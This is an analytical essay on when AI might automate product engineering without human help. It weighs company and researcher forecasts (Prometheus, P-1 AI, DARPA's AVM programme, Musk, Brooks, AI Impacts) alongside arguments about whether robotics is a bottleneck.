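Forecasts differ most about an even more ambitious milestone, "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that runs factories, mines and robots without any mental or physical help from people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, which is one reason to expect self-sufficient AI soon. But self-sufficient AI would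 have to mine its own ore, whereas a company can automate the whole development of a dishwasher pump while people still work in the mines. Lee could therefore be right about self-sufficiency even if level 4 arrives in the next decade.

### What the engineering start-ups promise

Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj run Prometheus, a start-up that aims to build an "artificial general engineer". They first discussed it publicly in June 2026, when they announced it had raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). Bezos said that getting 10% more thrust from an existing jet engine could take ten years because engines are so complex. He wants to give engineers tools that make the cycle from idea to production at least ten times faster.

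The tenfold claim is bold because faster design alone cannot achieve it. As with the pump, even if design took no time, everything else in the ten-year engine programme, including building, testing and certifying the new engine, would have to fit into one year. Prometheus aims to speed up prototyping as well as design, but Axios reports that it is not a robotics company and is not trying to automate factories. Bezos and Bajaj evidently think they can build most of an artificial engineer without robots, although they admit that there is no equivalent of the internet for manufacturing data to train it on.

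The founders have not given a date for their first product or said how they train their system, so nobody can check the claim yet. They also insist that success will lead to more human engineers, which suggests they mean levels 1 and 2. Both have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, and Bezos was the largest investor in the previous funding round of $6.2 billion.

P-1 AI, a much smaller company, has made a forecast that is easier to check. It makes Archie, an AI agent intended to automate the cognitive work of designing physical systems. Its chief executive, Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus, gave a timetable in May 2025 on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*. Archie would start with cooling systems for data centres, which have about a thousand unique parts, and move to products about ten times more complex each year.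 Industrial machinery would come next, then vehicles, then aircraft, which have about a million unique parts. On that schedule, Archie would reach aircraft in 2028 or 2029.

Eremenko's reasoning is mostly about data. He said that a model would ideally learn from millions of aircraft designs, but engineers have produced perhaps a thousand since the Wright brothers. P-1 AI therefore generates hypothetical designs from a catalogue of components and simulates how each design performs. For a product with a million unique parts, the catalogue might need 100 million to a billion components, and in 2025 the company was still building its catalogue by hand. Any errors in the simulator also carry over into the simulated data, a risk that Karlsen-Davies's pump measurements illustrate.

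Eremenko said that the plan needs no research breakthroughs. Yet in the same conversation he mentioned a kind of physical reasoning that his company does not know how to solve, and he expected a future generation of models to help. He also thought that language and vision might not be enough, and that engineering AI may need models that learn from sensor data, including touch. In other words, it may need physical grounding, which is knowledge of how materials, tools and machines behave, gained from acting on them or from data about such action. If he is right, the timetable depends partly on progress outside his company.

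His definition of "engineering AGI" doesn't include building anything. One measure is whether the system can reflect on its own design process and recognise where it could have gone wrong, and another is whether it can handle kinds of product it was not trained on. He also doesn't propose removing human oversight. When the hosts asked about mistakes, he answered that junior engineers make them too, and that companies already have reviews, milestones and tests to catch them. Archie can fit into the same system if its error rate is no worse than a person's. This arrangement is level 2, and the same error rate could be dangerous at level 3.

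Fourteen months later, P-1 AI (2026) announced a $50 million funding round and described Archie as working at the level of a junior mechanical and electrical engineer. The company had partnerships with makers of data-centre cooling and power equipment, and expected to begin its first automotive and aerospace partnerships later in 2026. This is compatible with the 2025 timetable but is weak evidence for it, because starting a partnership with an aerospace company is very different from designing an aircraft. The company also reported that Archie had completed "end-to-end engineering workflows" in a fraction of the usual time. It mentioned no physical prototypes, so these workflows probably don't cover the whole process from identifying a need to manufacturing a product. Eremenko had expected to measure Archie's error rate in a 2025 pilot, but the announcement doesn't give an error rate.

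Eremenko told Fortune that P-1 AI would not be "a 10-year moonshot". According to the same article, Autodesk and Siemens, two of the largest makers of engineering software, are working on elements of AI for engineering but are not attempting a general AI engineer. The difference in ambition may reflect the companies' business models as much as their views about the technology, since Autodesk and Siemens have customers who already pay for design tools, while a start-up has to persuade investors that something much bigger is coming.

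### A roboticist's five-year estimate

Levine, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose AI models for controlling robots. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he discussed when a robot could run a household by itself, cooking, cleaning, shopping and doing the laundry for six months or a year on general instructions. Levine was reluctant to name a year. He called five years a good median, which means 2030, only after Patel had narrowed the range to between five and ten, so the estimate is less considered than the date alone suggests.

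Levine had several reasons for optimism. Robots can perceive their surroundings much better than self-driving cars could in 2009, and language models give them some common sense about what is likely to go wrong. A robot that folds a shirt badly can also try again and learn from the mistake, whereas a driving error may kill someone. Hardware has also become cheaper. Levine used a $400,000 research robot in 2014, and Physical Intelligence now pays about $3,000 for each arm.

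Some of this applies to prototype work. A robot can reseal a leaking joint as easily as it can refold a shirt. But if it cracks the only impeller, the project is delayed until there is a replacement. Levine also thinks robots will not need great precision because they can correct their movements by watching the results. That should help with aligning a shaft, as long as the robot's sensors can detect the smallest errors that matter.

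Levine did not agree with Patel's suggestion that a robot able to run a house could do most manual jobs. He said he did not know enough about the range of physical work to give a percentage, and he expected people and robots working together to do better than either alone for some time. His 2030 estimate is therefore a forecast about housework, and his company benefits if investors believe it.

### The forecasts by subject

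The forecasts contradict one another less than their dates suggest, because they cover different subjects. Those about design ability fall mostly between 2027 and 2031, but they rely on software tasks, a scenario or a company's own plans. Only AI 2027 describes a world in which engineers have effectively stopped reviewing the work, which happens in its scenario because governments suspend the rules.

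| Subject | What would happen | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design ability | AI exceeds the best human at every cognitive task | AI 2027, April 2025 | December 2027 |
| Design ability | AI completes a 1,000-hour task 80% of the time | Extrapolation from METR's software tasks, March 2026 | December 2028 to January 2031 |
| Design ability | Archie handles aerospace systems with about a million unique parts | Eremenko, May 2025 | 2028 or 2029 |
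| Design ability | The cycle from idea to production becomes ten times faster | Bezos, June 2026 | None given |
| Robot ability | A robot runs a household by itself | Levine, September 2025 | 2030 (median) |
| Deployment | A robot does one useful job for real customers | Levine, September 2025 | 2026 or 2027 (a hope) |
| Deployment | AI agents make up 10% of engineering teams | Eremenko, May 2025 | About 2027 (a goal) |
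| Deployment | Factories make a million robots a month | AI 2027, April 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Deployment | AI runs factories, mines and robots without people | Cotra and Lee | Nearly imminent (Cotra); perhaps never (Lee) |

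## How earlier forecasts of engineering and robot automation turned out

Archie is Eremenko's second attempt to make engineering much faster. In 2010 he ran Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM) at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. AVM was a group of programmes that aimed to develop military vehicles in a fraction of the usual time. Its deadlines have passed, as have many that executives and researchers set for self-driving cars, robots and AI, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

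### DARPA's one-year vehicle

Eremenko wanted to "compress development timelines by at least 5X" (RF Globalnet, 2010), and Route Fifty's *DARPA wants to blow up military design process, start over* (2010) reported the same goal. DARPA's official programme page, *AVM*, includes a second goal that is easier to check, which was to design and build a complete infantry fighting vehicle (a vehicle that carries soldiers into combat) in one year.

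The model for this was the microchip industry. Eremenko and Wiedenman (2011), in *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)*, showed that the cost of aerospace systems had grown by 8–12% a year since 1960, while the cost of integrated circuits had hardly grown even as they became far more complex. AVM's designers would work more like chip designers, combining components from a library and verifying the design in software before anyone built it. A factory that could switch quickly between products would then make the vehicle. DARPA planned three public design contests, called the FANG challenges, for the drivetrain, the chassis and armour, and finally the whole vehicle.

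Eremenko and Wiedenman also described a pilot project in which an online community submitted 159 designs for a simple combat support vehicle. The design period lasted four weeks and the build took 14, so designing five times faster would have saved only about three of the 18 weeks. Similarly, instant design would not halve the time needed to develop a pump, because design takes up less than half of that time.

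The first contest began in January 2013 with more than 700 participants (DARPA, *Ready, Set, Design*, 2013). That April, DARPA awarded $1 million to a team of three people in Ohio, Texas and California (DARPA, 2013). *Using Public Competitions to Help Design Military Ground Vehicles* (Luskin, 2015) reports that engineers then built, tested and evaluated the winning design.

In February 2014, DARPA cancelled the other two contests (DARPA, 2014), and the programme ended without a complete vehicle. DARPA said military design requires specific engineering qualifications and involves sensitive material that the public should not see. It also said the early results were good enough to give the tools to industry years ahead of schedule, but admitted that even its most developed software was less mature than a commercial product.

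DARPA missed the one-year goal. It is unclear whether it achieved the fivefold speed-up, because its announcement doesn't include a measurement, and calculating one would be hard without a similar, conventionally developed power pack for comparison. DARPA nevertheless judged the programme a success, claiming on an archived page that the test data "verified the new design paradigm". *Crowdsourcing the New New Thing?* (Hasik, 2014) more cautiously saw "measured promise". The Marine Corps eventually bought an amphibious vehicle developed from an existing Italian design.

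DARPA's stated reasons for ending the AVM contests concerned qualifications and secrecy, and people could build the power pack, so a lack of robots doesn't explain why AVM stopped short. A forecaster who had considered only whether the software would work would have missed both of DARPA's reasons.

Data may have been another difficulty. AVM was "highly dependent" on accurate models of components and manufacturing processes, according to CPS-VO's *DARPA AVM Program*, an archive of the programme's work. Eremenko and Wiedenman estimated that the library would need more than 70,000 parts, with data on properties such as heat, vibration and failure modes. The catalogue Eremenko now thinks Archie needs for aircraft would be over a thousand times larger. AI may make such a catalogue easier to build, and his 2028–2029 date depends on it doing so.

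### Musk's dates for cars and robots

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla did not demonstrate such a drive that year. At an investor event in April 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. The service had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), a yearly review of robot forecasts by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot. Brooks reports that Musk promised in October 2025 to have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then in November reduced this to doubling the fleet, to about 60. Musk also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston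 in 2025, but Brooks found that it had reached none of them.

Brooks's mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, says that every Tesla driverless taxi still had a human driver either inside it or in a car following it. Brooks is a persistent critic of Musk, so his account is not neutral.

Musk's forecasts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, have slipped in a similar way. On an earnings call in January 2025, he said that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 that year. He doubted it would reach that number but expected several thousand, and was confident that some would be doing useful work by December. On the January 2026 call, he said that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. He now expected significant production around the end of 2026, a date that has not yet passed.

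Other executives also made poor forecasts. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, compiled from executives' statements around 2017. By his count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true. He also recalls a 2022 report by the data company PitchBook, which forecast that electric air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The actual revenue was zero, and two of the companies developing them, Volocopter and Lilium, had become insolvent.

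But companies with something to sell sometimes forecast correctly. Waymo, Google's self-driving taxi company, promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. It promised to open in five more American cities in 2026, and Brooks expects it to do so. Waymo was extending a service that already worked in three cities, whereas Musk was predicting when one that did not yet work anywhere would arrive. For the same reason, an engineering company's promise to sell a working design tool to ten more customers deserves more trust than a promise to design an aircraft.

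### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and intends to review them until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. By mid-2026 he had judged all the predictions dated before 2030, seven of them ahead of time, and 19 remained.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Predicted date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A successor to deep learning becomes the "next big thing" in AI | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models filled this role in 2023 |
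| Driverless taxis operate in 50 large US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo operated in five in 2025 and planned ten by the end of 2026 |
| A driverless taxi picks up and drops off anywhere within an area of one city | 2032 or later | Waymo offered something close to this by the start of 2025 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 or later | They had less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| A laboratory robot finds its way around almost any US home | 2026 or later | Brooks knew of no demonstration |
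| A conversational agent with long-term context is in use | 2025 | Not achieved, by Brooks's scoring |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | Brooks knew of no city planning it, except perhaps Singapore |

Brooks considers the results pretty good, and thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. But a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct whether the event happens the day after the date, a century later or never. Brooks scores the electric-car prediction as correct even though he calls it "probably wildly optimistic". His scorecard is therefore good evidence that he resisted the enthusiasm of 2018, but weak evidence that he can predict when something will happen.

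His clearest miss is the taxi service, which he says arrived eight years earlier than he predicted. He does not fully concede the miss, because Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff. Yet when he judged his prediction about 50 cities, he counted services with remote staff, knowing he would win anyway. If he also counted them when judging the taxi service, his 2032 prediction would be wrong.

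A scorecard also leaves out developments the forecaster did not think to predict. Brooks made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an average growth rate of 38% a year. He calls this a surprise that he missed. It is also one of the best counterexamples to the idea that physical technology always spreads slowly, although SpaceX created about half the demand by launching its own satellites.

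Brooks has a commercial interest as well. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, so it benefits if customers doubt the promises of humanoid-robot makers. His scepticism about robot hands may still be right.

### Researchers' forecasts of essays and laundry

Researchers usually have less commercial interest in their forecasts than executives do, but respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey were still too cautious about two digital tasks and too hopeful about a physical one. The median respondent expected AI to write simple Python algorithms by about 2024 and a high-school history essay good enough for high marks by about 2026. Language models were doing both by 2023. The 2016 forecast for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant was about 2022, but when AI Impacts asked again in 2023, respondents thought it could still take up to ten more years.

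The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its own panel's forecasts. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The best score reached 33%. The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, given the institute's caveat about the problem sets, but the panel's time-horizon forecast also looks too cautious.

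These errors are less independent than they look. If one improvement in training methods raises scores on many programming and mathematics tests, a panel that didn't foresee it will underestimate all of those scores, so ten benchmark forecasts that were too low may reflect a single missed development.

### Ability often arrives long before wide use

So far, forecasters generally seem to have expected AI to gain digital abilities later than it did, and physical machines to spread sooner than they did. A simple explanation is that physical work is harder than forecasters think.

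That explanation may be right, but most of the digital forecasts above come from research panels asked what AI would be able to do, while most of the physical ones come from executives saying what their companies would sell. Of the sources here, only the AI Impacts survey asked the same people similar questions about both kinds of task. It supports the pattern, but that support comes from three of its 32 tasks.

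Physical ability can also improve quickly. In 2004, DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none finished. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course (DARPA, 2014). Someone who watched the first race would probably have expected a longer wait. Driverless taxi services didn't start until the following decade, and in 2025 they still covered only a few cities.

Digital products can spread slowly too. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives the example of Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Developers started a free version, Linux, in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Copying Linux cost almost nothing, but companies were slow to adopt it because they had to change how they worked, and some preferred to see how it turned out for others.

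Brooks thinks that forecasters go wrong by confusing four speeds:

- A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can grow within months.
- Software typically needs twenty years or more to reach wide use, and hardware needs longer.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of wide use.

In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway. In August 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the cars there.

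One of Brooks's readers objected that these cycles are getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different. That belief has often been wrong, but this doesn't show that it is wrong now. AI systems can speed up parts of research and programming themselves, which Unix could not do. They can do less to speed up the parts of deployment that depend on factories, customers and regulators.

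The difference between ability and wide use therefore explains the record better than the difference between digital and physical. One exception is folding laundry, an ability that the researchers expected too soon. For product engineering, the record suggests that experts may be too cautious about when an AI system will first design a good pump for an engineer to review, and that companies are probably too optimistic about when most pumps will reach the market that way. The first closed-loop laboratory at level 4 falls in between, because it needs physical skill but, like the vehicles in the desert race, has to work in only one place.

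### Human help that customers don't see

Vague wording makes many of these forecasts hard to score. Scoring Musk's forecast of "useful" robots requires a definition of "useful", and scoring DARPA's fivefold speed-up requires a baseline. The most important ambiguity in forecasts about self-driving cars was what human help was allowed.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed how much Waymo's cars relied on human help, which passengers could easily have missed on an ordinary day. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions across the city.

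An engineering company could create the same impression by advertising AI that designs parts without review while paying engineers in another office to check the system's low-confidence designs. The service would look like level 3 to a customer but would be level 2 for the hardest parts. Anyone forecasting engineering without human oversight should therefore state whether remote checks count and how whoever judges the outcome will find out about them.

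### How much wider a forecast should be

The famous failures make forecasters look worse than they are. People remember Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis because the number was huge and he is well known, but few remember that Waymo opened in Atlanta when it said it would. Brooks's list of executives' forecasts also comes from a time of unusual excitement about self-driving cars, so its score of zero out of 18 is not a fair estimate of how often company forecasts come true.

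These cases are too few to calculate a reliable correction from, and most were picked because somebody found them striking. They do show how large the errors can be. AI took about seven years to write good school essays instead of the expected ten. Waymo took about seven years to offer a service that Brooks had put at least 14 years away. Other forecasts were too optimistic. Researchers expected laundry to take six years, but it was still unsolved after seven. Six years after Musk predicted a million robotaxis within about a year, Tesla had around 30 supervised ones.

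A reasonable rule of thumb for forecasts of ability from people with little to sell is to halve the shortest wait and double the longest. The extrapolation from METR's software tasks put 80% success on a 1,000-hour task between December 2028 and January 2031, a wait of roughly two to four years from October 2026. The rule widens that to between one and eight and a half years, or late 2027 to early 2035. The wider range allows only for errors as large as those in past forecasts. If mechanical design lags far behind software, the range must also move later.

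When a company forecasts a date for something that does not yet work anywhere, that date is best treated as close to the earliest possible one, and the actual wait could be several times longer. Eremenko's 2028 or 2029 for aircraft-scale systems would then be the start of a range that extends well into the 2030s. Forecasts that depend on permission as well as technical ability should also be moved later. AVM's designers, for example, had a working power pack when DARPA decided that the public should not design the rest of the vehicle.

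## The argument that robotics must come first, and the replies

DARPA's vehicle programme and the other past projects had people to do the building, so they provide little evidence on whether an AI engineer needs robots. The claim that robotics is the bottleneck has to be judged on the reasons people give for it. There are at least three, and each needs different evidence.

- The learning claim is about knowledge. It assumes that good engineering depends on knowing how materials, tools and machines behave, that most of this knowledge is not in any text or database, and that a system can acquire it only by acting on the world. If so, an AI system without a robot will keep designing parts that look right and fail.
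- The execution claim is about hands. It assumes that something has to build and test each prototype, and that people cannot or will not do this for an AI system. The system could then know everything about pumps and never finish one.
- The speed claim is about time. It assumes that physical work takes up most of a project, that faster design does not shorten it, and that only robots can. AI could then engineer a pump without robots, but not much sooner than people do now.

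If the learning claim is true, level 3, where nobody reviews the design, will come later, and perhaps level 2 will too. The execution claim matters mainly for level 4, where AI also builds and tests. The speed claim doesn't imply a later first success at any level that lets people do the building, but it does imply that people will gain less from that success.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

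The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and argued that some jobs had been hard to automate because programmers could not write code for tasks whose rules nobody could state.

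Machine learning has weakened that argument. A face-recognition system learns from a huge number of photographs, and nobody has to explain what makes a face familiar. So tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but seldom write down, is now an obstacle only because there are too few examples to learn it from.

Karvonen, in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, argues that manufacturing leaves few detailed records of how the work is done. Karvonen has worked in AI research and machined prototype parts for rocket engines, and wrote the essay after AI models of early 2025 failed to plan the machining of a simple brass part. Software engineers don't record all their reasoning either, but their code and version histories show in detail what they did. Machinists leave behind a finished part, and they seldom record how the tool, the metal and the clamp affected one another,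 because showing an apprentice is quicker than writing it all down.

For example, the usual advice for turning a long, thin part on a lathe is to take several light cuts. Karvonen learned to start with a bar four times too thick and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal stops the part from bending. This trick takes one sentence to explain, and now that Karvonen has published it, a language model can learn it. But a workshop depends on many such tricks, and machinists have little reason to publish them.

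Karvonen's next reason is that physical work lacks the quick, easy feedback available in programming. Developers have made AI systems much better at programming through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and receives a score for each. This works well for code because a computer can run it and check the result almost immediately. In physical work, a badly made part may show up only as a slightly higher failure rate years later, and bad waterproofing may go unnoticed until something rots.

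Attempts are also expensive. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade, lost tens of thousands more in revenue by working slowly, and warns that a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands. Even at $100 an attempt, a million attempts would cost $100 million. Human apprentices are affordable because they learn from far fewer attempts.

### Moravec's paradox supports both sides

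In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had about a billion years to improve perception and movement but perhaps less than 100,000 to improve abstract thought.

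In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) accepts part of this explanation and refines it. Erdil estimates that the connections in a human brain hold about 100 terabytes of information, 250,000 times more than the roughly 400 megabytes in the human genome. Because the genome is too small to store our skills, evolution must have improved how the brain learns them, especially those that are both very old and important for survival.

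Everyone inherits this improved machinery, so people differ little in such skills and think of them as easy. Erdil concludes that AI will probably automate a task earlier if the best people are much better at it than the typical person with the same training. By this reasoning, AI is likely to automate research and programming early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

Mechanical design is a recent skill, and some designers are far better than others, so it looks more like research than plumbing. Erdil's version of the paradox therefore suggests that AI will design a good pump before a robot can seal one. That order supports the execution claim but counts against the learning claim.

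Moravec's own explanation is more favourable to the learning claim. He thought abstract reasoning works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. When an engineer looks at a drawing and worries that the hose will slip off, the worry may, on Moravec's view, depend on a lifetime of handling hoses.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers concentrate on tasks where people and computers differ, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. They rarely discuss tasks such as noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or predicting share prices, which is hard for both. Reasoning was easy for computers only in closed settings such as chess, where the rules are complete. Vision was a standard example of something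 too hard for AI until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Narayanan thinks robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time.

His criticism seems right, and it means that the paradox can't settle whether AI will learn to design or to build first. It also suggests a better way to divide up engineering, into closed and open problems. Checking whether a bolt fits its hole and foreseeing everything that hot detergent will do to a seal are both desk work, but the first is a closed problem, like chess, and the second is an open one.

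### Learning from work that others do

The learning claim is weakest in assuming that an AI system must do the physical work itself. A system can also learn about the physical world from data on what people and other machines have done.

An AI system could learn some manufacturing skills from simulation. Karvonen concedes that computer-aided manufacturing software, which plans the movements of machine tools, can accurately simulate most machining operations. A system could use it to test millions of machining plans and learn not to place clamps where they block the tool. But many manufacturing processes have no good simulation, and Karlsen-Davies's pumps did not perform as the flow model predicted. Machinists complain about engineers who know the formulas and the CAD software but not what a workshop can make. A system trained only on simulations could have the same weakness.

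Machine logs come closer to real experience. A machine tool can record its movements, spindle load and vibration, and an inspection machine can then measure the finished part. These records show what someone tried and what happened, which is much of what an apprentice learns from. But they omit whatever the sensors miss. A fingertip can feel a step of a thousandth of an inch that would be invisible on video. Companies also tend to keep this data private.

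Human reports can fill some of the gaps. Engineers often learn from a technician that a pump leaks. An AI system could receive the same report, ask for a photograph of the joint, and have the technician tighten the clamp and run the test again.

One prototype gives only a handful of results, but AI systems need a lot of data. Erdil argues that the brain must have better learning algorithms than current AI, because AI systems still do worse at some tasks despite using far more data and at least as much computing power. An engineer who learns from three failed seals may be drawing on decades of everyday experience with water, rubber and glue.

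An AI company can partly make up for this by pooling results across customers. If it ran 5,000 customer projects a year and received 20 test results from each, it would collect 100,000 results a year, far more than any one engineer sees. Whether that is enough would have to be tested, and the answer probably differs by process. There would be plenty of results to pool for common processes such as machining and injection moulding, but few for a new seal material used in one product.

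Another reply is that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, makes this case in an AI Frontiers essay. He argues that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so capable engineering AI would lead to capable robots.

If designing machines and controlling robots need the same understanding, then clumsy robots are also evidence that AI does not yet have it. Robots would then be a useful indicator of progress, but not a prerequisite for it. However, Binder is discussing a system that can do all remote work, and a system that only designs pumps could need much less of that understanding.

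### Paying other people to build

A simple reply to the execution claim is that someone else can do the physical work. Contract manufacturers make parts from other companies' drawings, so a firm without a workshop can send a file and receive a casing by post. Machine tools and 3D printers already do much of the cutting and shaping automatically. People still have to load the machines, finish the parts, seal the joints and run the tests, but an AI system could hire them as a human engineer would.

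This reply works for level 3 but not for level 4. Anyone who says AI needs robots to engineer a product is therefore either talking about level 4 or assuming that human help will be unavailable.

Even level 4 may depend more on software than on better robot hands. Binder notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, use them to farm and weld. Simple hardware can evidently do skilled work when a competent person controls it. But these examples don't show that it can work quickly or cheaply, since remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

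Hiring people creates a subtler problem for level 3, because technicians often correct a design while they build it, as Atabey did with Turgul's pump. If they did this for an AI system, they could make a bad design look successful. For the result to count as engineering without human oversight, the technician would have to build the design as drawn and report any fault, such as a leak. The AI system would then have to work out the repair and include it in the next version.

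### The industrial explosion

The idea of people working under AI direction is also the starting point of a much larger argument, from the research group Forethought. *The industrial explosion* argues that once AI can supply abundant expert thinking, physical production will grow at an accelerating rate. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, lists three stages:

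1. AI directs human workers.
2. Robots and automated factories make more robots and factories without people.
3. Machines build products with atomic precision.

The essay bases its estimate for AI-directed labour on differences between workers and between firms. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. Firms two standard deviations above the mean were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. If AI could raise all workers and firms to roughly these levels, workers would be about twice as productive and firms about three times, for a combined sixfold gain. The essay calls it aggressive to assume that production would then double six times as quickly, because new factories would still take time to build. Davidson, who co-wrote it, also doubts that instructions alone can turn an average worker into a top one.

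With robots, the quantity to estimate is how long they would take to double their own number. The essay suggests about a year with present technology and abundant AI labour, though it also calls a few years likely for the initial doublings. After that it relies on experience curves, the tendency of production to become cheaper as cumulative output grows. The calculation goes like this:

- About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Using 5% of that would provide 10¹⁶ watts, enough for 10¹⁴ robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does.
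- Manufacturers had made fewer than 10⁵ humanoid robots, so production could grow by a factor of 10⁹ before energy ran short.
- The essay assumes that the doubling time falls tenfold each time production grows by a factor of somewhere between 10 and 100,000. The middle assumption is a factor of 1,000.
- A factor of 10⁹ is three factors of 1,000, so the doubling time falls 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times, from a year to about nine hours. The most cautious assumption gives a few days.

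The most aggressive assumption gives a doubling time of about a thirtieth of a second. No factory could copy itself that fast, so the curve is unreliable that far beyond the data. The essay also warns that factories, machines and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots and hold them back.

Binder reaches a similar starting speed by a different method. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast an economy could expand if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, says the result holds even under heavy regulation.

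Starting from today's economy would be slower. In Binder's model, once AI can do people's cognitive work, electricity generation doubles in about four years and overall production doubles in several years. Robot production in the model rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Readers of *The industrial explosion* raised several objections to its projected growth rates, and Davidson answered many of them. One reader pointed out that a new mine takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility decision, then about 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson replied that a three-year construction time doesn't prevent annual doubling, because builders could start enough mines to multiply capacity by eight every three years. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out exploration. With annual doubling and a ten-year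 delay, mine developers would have to plan for about a thousand times present demand.

Another reader argued that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make new panels, which takes one to four years with current technology. Others replied that physics allows much faster growth, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double in days. The limit therefore applies to the early doublings but not necessarily to later ones.

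Investment may also fall short. Davidson acknowledged that the estimates implicitly assume people reinvest all output, while today they reinvest only about 20%. At that rate, a doubling estimated to take one year would take five. Another objection was that production lines have many quirks that only their workers know, such as a screw that needs tightening before a machine will run. The learning claim therefore applies to factories as much as to product design.

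Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it plausible that AI would improve very quickly after it automates AI research, but criticises the wider debate because almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies would be to build. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence that factories will.

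For the next few years, the estimates by Denain and Rivière are more useful. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Present supplies of precision gearboxes would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even the higher range is below the million robots a month that AI 2027 expects two years earlier. But Denain and Rivière, unlike AI 2027, assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion.

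None of these arguments shows that AI can become a good engineer without robots. Forethought and Binder start with AI that already matches people at cognitive work and argue about what would happen next, so they assume that the learning claim is false. If that assumption is right, engineering ability comes first and mass-produced robots are one of its results.

### A twelve-month project

The speed claim is easiest to check with an invented example. Suppose a new pump takes 12 months, in stages that don't overlap: 4 for design, 5 for making and testing prototypes, and 3 for approvals and suppliers.

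| Change | Design | Making and testing | Approvals and suppliers | Total in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Making and testing twice as fast | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Both | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.9 |

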